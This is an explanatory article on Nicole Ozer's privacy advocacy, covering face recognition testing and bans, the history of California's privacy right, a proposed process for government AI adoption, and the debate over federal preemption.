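The test showed that Rekognition, as Amazon supplied it, could produce false matches even from clear photos of well-known people, but it did not give an error rate for police work. The ACLU searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false and the test could not measure how often the software finds the right person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more real ones, and Amazon's rerun did not settle whether a 99 percent threshold would still be useful to detectives. Detectives often have only a blurred or angled image and may search far more than 25,000 photos,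 which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. However, an officer may check a match before acting on it.

The racial gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The software may have been less accurate on darker faces, the arrest photos may have included a disproportionate number of people of color, or both. Such a disproportion would give members of Congress who are people of color more potential lookalikes. Either cause could put innocent people of color at greater risk in a real search. By early 2022, at least three Black men in the United States were known to have been arrested because of false face recognition matches.

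### San Francisco's ban and what followed

Cagle then led the campaign to ban city use of face recognition. In 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 10 to 1 to adopt a surveillance ordinance similar to Ozer's model. The ordinance also barred city departments from using face recognition, the first such ban in an American city. The ban went further than the 2014 model, which let elected officials approve any technology they thought worthwhile. In a letter to the board, published by the ACLU of Northern California, the coalition behind the ordinance opposed face surveillance "regardless of its accuracy." On that view, more accurate software would be worse because it would let the government track people more reliably.

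The ban has considerable gaps. It does not apply to private businesses, and it lets the city buy products that include face recognition as long as nobody uses that function. The district attorney and sheriff can exempt their technologies from the ordinance by certifying that compliance would obstruct their work. The 2025 audit found 26 exempt technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's, and listed face recognition software among the examples for both.

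San Francisco voters loosened the rules for the police in March 2024 by approving Proposition E. Police no longer need an approved policy for public safety cameras or for drones in vehicle pursuits, including drones whose video they may analyze with face recognition. They can also try new technology for a year before proposing a policy, and keep using it until the board decides. The measure was meant to cut paperwork, which Santa Clara's sheriff had also complained about eight years earlier.

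In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face recognition. IBM withdrew from the general face recognition business that week, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice. The ACLU had pressed Amazon on this for two years, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered at least as much. A moratorium binds only the company that adopts it, and police can still buy from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI.

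Other governments have both adopted and loosened limits on face recognition. Portland, Oregon, extended its restrictions to private businesses. California barred police from using face recognition on body camera footage in 2020, but let the ban expire at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and relaxed the ban two years later. In February 2026 Milwaukee's police chief announced a moratorium on face recognition, and the ACLU of Wisconsin urged him to follow through.

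There is no complete count of the American police forces that use face recognition. Georgetown University researchers estimated in 2016 that at least a quarter of state and local agencies could run searches, either on their own system or through another agency. Police can also get around a local ban by asking a neighboring department to run the search.

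## Later posts and proposals on privacy and AI

From 2024, Ozer worked on broader questions than those addressed by surveillance ordinances and face recognition bans, which each dealt with one kind of government power. She examined why American privacy law offers so little protection and how a government should decide whether to use AI at all.

### Harvard, UC Law San Francisco and EFF

Ozer was a technology and human rights fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights in 2024 and 2025. She began the fellowship while still at the ACLU, which she left in 2025. Her main work as a fellow was a long paper on the history of privacy law.

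On September 17, 2025, UC Law San Francisco launched the Center for Constitutional Democracy with Ozer as its first executive director. According to the school, its donors fund the center, which does research, trains students and files briefs in cases about constitutional rights. Ozer ran it for less than nine months. The work log on UC Law SF's *Center for Constitutional Democracy* page lists about twenty talks, panels and interviews from that period, but only two court filings. In October 2025 the center joined the ACLU affiliate and EFF in a brief in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*, a California privacy case. In May 2026 Ozer and the law professor Susan Freiwald asked the California Supreme Court to review two cases on the meaning of CalECPA. The center also started an online law journal that publishes articles within six weeks of accepting them, and a project in which law students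 make civics videos for schools.

In January 2026, California Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Ozer to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency. Melissa Hooper took over the center on August 17, 2026. Ozer remains affiliated with it as a senior scholar, according to UC Law SF.

By then Ozer was running EFF, which combines lawsuits, policy work and activism with making software, such as the tracker blocker Privacy Badger. She started on June 1, 2026, after EFF announced the change in March, according to FOSS Force's *Nicole Ozer Becomes EFF's Executive Director as Cohn Returns to the Courtroom* (2026). Her predecessor, Cindy Cohn, had been executive director since 2015 and the group's legal director for 15 years before that. In the 1990s Cohn led *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a successful free speech challenge to export limits on encryption. EFF said Cohn was leaving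 because she wanted to go back to suing the government. Her post *Onward, Friends* (2026) marked her last day on June 16.

Ozer set out her plans in a July statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). She wants EFF to fight government and corporate surveillance, preserve encryption and online anonymity, make AI respect fundamental rights, and defend developers' right to build. She celebrated *Chatrie v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had just upheld privacy in location data. Although she wants strict rules for AI, she objected to a federal order that told the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest technology. The government withdrew the order two weeks later.

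The statement sets out directions more than new programs, and it is too early to judge her leadership by results. She discussed the job on a Techdirt podcast in August (Techdirt, 2026). In September, Alexander Macgillivray joined EFF's board (Richman, 2026). Macgillivray was once Twitter's top lawyer and later helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. His appointment adds AI policy experience to EFF, though it may not have been Ozer's decision.

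### The 1972 right to privacy and what came after

In November 1972, 62.9 percent of California voters approved a measure adding privacy to the list of inalienable rights in their state constitution. The text adds little more than the word "privacy", so its meaning depends heavily on what supporters told voters. They promised it would stop government and business from stockpiling unnecessary information about people, or collecting it for one purpose and using it for another. Only a "compelling public need" could justify an exception.

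Ozer (2025), in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, calls this the last truly comprehensive privacy law in the United States. She means that it restricts companies as well as the state, applies to every industry, and protects personal decisions as well as personal data. Later laws, such as the California Consumer Privacy Act, fail at least one of these tests. A reader who cared only about detailed rules for companies might rank the laws differently.

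Most later privacy laws rely on notice and choice, which lets a company collect data if it tells people and they agree or fail to opt out. Ozer wants substantive limits, which forbid some collection and some uses even if people have agreed to them. For example, under notice and choice, a flashlight app can record its users' locations once they tap "I agree". A substantive limit could forbid this because the app does not need location data to work.

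Ozer argues against relying on consent. She says that people underestimate how hard it is to refuse, and that refusing is hardest for those with the least power. A person applying for public benefits cannot easily turn down the agency's form. She quotes the law professor Daniel Solove, who calls consent in privacy law "a complete fiction".

Much of the paper argues that stronger rules were once a realistic option. At a symposium in 1968, the law professor Arthur Miller argued that nobody should collect certain kinds of sensitive data. In the early 1970s, Computer People for Peace, a group of workers in the young computer industry, asked Congress to put the burden of protecting privacy on data collectors. The group also wanted a right to have data deleted and a ban on requiring people to give up personal information in exchange for services.

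Ozer names three forces that turned the law away from such ideas. The first was the war on drugs and the law and order politics that preceded it, which expanded police surveillance and forced activists to spend their energy resisting new powers. The second was Alan Westin, an influential privacy scholar. In 1967 he had warned that officials would justify surveillance in the name of social values, but by 1972 he was arguing that society needed data and that fair procedures could manage the risks.

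The third was Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who chaired a federal advisory committee on computer records in 1972 and 1973. Some of its 30 members wanted to limit data collection, and they discussed how poor people had less power to refuse it. But the committee settled on the Fair Information Principles, which stress openness and fair handling of records. It acknowledged that these principles could not determine which data an organization should record.

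Congress then did less than the committee had asked. The Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies but left businesses to another commission, with Ware as vice-chair. In 1977 that commission treated the cost to companies as the strongest argument against privacy rules and recommended little for the private sector.

This history is persuasive about what happened but less so about why. Ozer acknowledges that no transcripts of the advisory committee's final meetings survive, so nobody can say for certain why its members chose the milder approach. Ware said he wanted something the real world would accept. Since Congress and the Ford White House cut back even the mild version, a bolder report might well have achieved nothing. That would make Ware less important than Ozer suggests, but it supports her larger point that good proposals fail without political power behind them.

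California's own privacy right also became weaker. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), a case about drug tests for college athletes, the state's Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion. The court also stopped requiring defendants to show a compelling interest in every case. Ozer argues that this reversed the burden voters had placed on whoever invades someone's privacy. Justice Stanley Mosk made a similar complaint in dissent.

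In *Golden State Sword*, a 2024 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, she urges California courts to "fully revitalize the reach and intended power" of the 1972 right, as UC Law San Francisco quotes her. This would need no new statute, since the right already applies to companies and people can already sue under it. In March 2026 she presented the article's argument to the Assembly's privacy committee. The obstacle is *Hill*, which lower courts have to follow until the state's Supreme Court changes course. The world's largest data-collecting companies also grew up in the one state with this right, which shows that strong constitutional language is not enough without enforcement.

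Ozer thinks advocates need a broad social movement to win new laws. In 2012 she asked why online privacy had no such movement, and in 2025 she found real progress. She recalls that when she started in the early 2000s, it was hard to interest grassroots groups in technology at all. In 2018 the ACLU could quickly bring together more than 85 racial justice, religious, immigrant and civil rights groups against Amazon's sale of face recognition to police. She says more than 50 universities now belong to a network that trains people for this kind of work.

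Ozer considers storytelling the movement's weakest point. Advocates get lost in legal and technical detail, while companies repeat a few simple messages: technology is good for the world, its critics are Luddites, its spread is inevitable, and it is too complicated for outsiders to regulate. If those messages fail, companies call technology a neutral tool. She points out that this contradicts their claim that technology is good for the world. When Amazon came under pressure over face recognition, Jeff Bezos said society would eventually develop an "immune response" to bad uses.

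Ozer also tells advocates not to give up a substantive demand just because a lawmaker calls it unreasonable, but to treat that reaction as a sign that they have more persuading to do. This advice is in some tension with her own record, since CalECPA passed in a softened form with support from some of the companies she now describes as opponents of regulation. It makes more sense as a warning against conceding too early than as a rule against compromise.

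### A process for deciding whether to use AI

In June 2026 Ozer turned part of this program into instructions for state officials in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that she wrote with B. Hirsch, according to her later citation. They think officials tend to ask how to use an AI system before asking why they want it or whether they should have it. The process they propose covers any system that could affect people's rights, opportunities, well-being or safety, even if a company donates it.

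It has four steps. First, after consulting the people affected and hearing about solutions that don't involve AI, an agency states the problem it wants to solve. Second, it publishes an AI Impact Assessment for public comment, which explains how the system works, what data went into it, the evidence that it does its job, what it costs, what harm it could do and what the alternatives are. Vendors cannot cite trade secrets to block the review. Third, the agency can go ahead only if the evidence shows that the public benefits "substantially outweigh" the potential harms. Fourth, the agency re-evaluates the system within two years and regularly after that, and stops using it if it no longer meets the same standard.

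Their main cautionary example is Michigan, which bought a $47 million automated system to detect unemployment fraud. They report that the system had a false positive rate of 93 percent, and that the state paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit and another $78 million for a replacement. The 93 percent must be the share of fraud findings that were wrong. The term normally means the share of honest claimants who were accused, but in that case Michigan would have accused nearly everyone who applied.

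The difference matters when an agency is deciding whether to buy software. Suppose a state food assistance office is considering a program that flags fraudulent applications. The office receives 100,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them fraudulent. The vendor shows that the program catches 80 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags only 5 percent of honest applicants.

First, the office talks to applicants and caseworkers. They might say that a confusing question about income causes many of the suspicious-looking applications, in which case a clearer form could be a cheaper fix. Suppose the office rewrites the question and still has the 2,000 fraudulent applications.

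The impact assessment then shows that, by the vendor's percentages, the software would flag 1,600 fraudulent applications and 4,900 honest ones, so about three quarters of its 6,500 flags would be wrong. The office would also have to check whether the mistakes disproportionately affect some groups, such as people with limited English.

The third step depends on what a flag does. If it stops payment, 4,900 honest households wait for food money each year, and the office would struggle to show that the benefits substantially outweigh that. If it only tells a caseworker to read the file, the checks take 3,250 hours, at half an hour each. Checking the same number of files at random would find only about 130 cases of fraud, so the software would make each hour of checking about twelve times as productive. The office might reasonably approve it if a person makes the decision and appeals are quick.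 In the fourth step, the office would compare the real error rates with the vendor's and check whether caseworkers had started to approve flags without reading the files.

The process has no threshold for "substantially" better and no method for comparing stolen money with a family's missed meals. Ozer and Hirsch give strong weight to the views of the people affected, but applicants and taxpayers may disagree. Under this standard, an agency would also reject a system whose benefits only modestly exceed its harms. If the estimates are sound, that means losing a real benefit. The standard is easier to defend if vendors routinely exaggerate, as the memo assumes, because the required margin then corrects for their optimism.

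Some uses never reach the four steps, because Ozer and Hirsch would prohibit them in advance:

- social scoring, which rates people on their behavior
- emotion recognition
- face surveillance and other biometric surveillance
- AI in predictive policing and in "family policing", a critical term for child welfare investigations
- AI control over a person's life or liberty, including in criminal justice and immigration

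The last item is the hardest to interpret because Ozer and Hirsch do not say how much influence an AI tool must have over a decision to "control" it. According to the memo, 60 percent of Americans live where courts use some kind of AI tool to assess the risk of releasing people before trial. These tools may not qualify, since a judge can ignore the score.

The process closely resembles the surveillance ordinance that Ozer helped write in 2014, which also required an impact report, public comment and yearly review. The memo sets a higher standard for approval, and its bans are new. The process could run into the same trouble with compliance. California already requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated systems, but the Federation of American Scientists memo notes that the state's technology department reported having none, despite public examples that looked worrying. An agency that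 decides for itself which systems count as high-risk can avoid the process. Ozer and Hirsch therefore want a public inventory of all AI systems, and they want both officials and members of the public to be able to enforce the rules.

### Surveillance capitalism and federal preemption

The memo is about government, but Ozer sees the data businesses collect as part of the same problem. Her fall 2026 AFT article uses the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for collecting personal information for profit. A company attracts people with a free service, records what they do, and uses those records to sell advertising aimed at them. Some companies also sell the information to data brokers, whose lists have labels such as "getting divorced" and "political affiliation". AI makes these collections more revealing because it can combine scattered records into a profile of one person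 at very low cost.

Ozer wants a law that bans certain kinds of data collection and use. Until one exists, she recommends tools such as Privacy Badger and California's online service for making data brokers delete a person's information. She presents these as self-defense and thinks it is practically impossible for many people to opt out of tracking completely.

The usual objection to strict privacy rules is that they would deprive people of AI's benefits. Ozer presents it mainly as a lobbying claim that AI will help all of society and regulation will stifle innovation. A stronger version is that researchers often find valuable uses for data that nobody foresaw when collecting it, and a rule that ties data to its original purpose would block some of those uses. Westin's 1972 book contains a similar argument for large collections of records. Even a test for racial bias, which Ozer's own impact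 assessment would call for, may require information about people's race.

In her July statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Ozer answers that the choice between innovation and civil liberties is a false one. The memo partly supports this, since it endorses AI for translation, emergency planning and scientific research. AI can translate a public notice without anyone's personal records, but some medical research requires them, so the trade-off is real for such uses. Much would depend on the law's exceptions, which Ozer does not specify in the AFT article.

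Ozer's most immediate demand is that no federal privacy or AI law include preemption, a provision that stops states from enforcing their own laws or passing new ones. She argues that Congress moves too slowly to keep up with technology, so preemption would freeze whatever rules Congress chose. She wants federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", with every state free to go further.

Companies reply that a growing "patchwork" of state laws is hard to comply with. Ozer answers that they helped create it, because their lobbyists push weak bills in state capitols and then cite the variety of state laws in Washington as a reason for preemption. She adds that the technology industry spent more than $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. Her argument is a fair reason to doubt the companies' motives, but it does not show that compliance is easy. A small firm with customers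 in every state may struggle with dozens of different rules, and a federal floor would leave most of those differences in place. Uniform rules would limit states' freedom to respond when Congress does not, and Ozer values that freedom much more than uniformity.

The dispute was still open at the end of November 2026. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. According to UC Law SF, legal experts called the order mostly "political theater" in a *San Francisco Examiner* article that quoted Ozer. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill targets state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed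 Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Such a law might leave in place state rules on how agencies use AI, such as those in Ozer's memo, but block state limits on the data that developers collect to build it.

EPIC, another privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can override these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if EPIC is right, Congress can still override them by statute.
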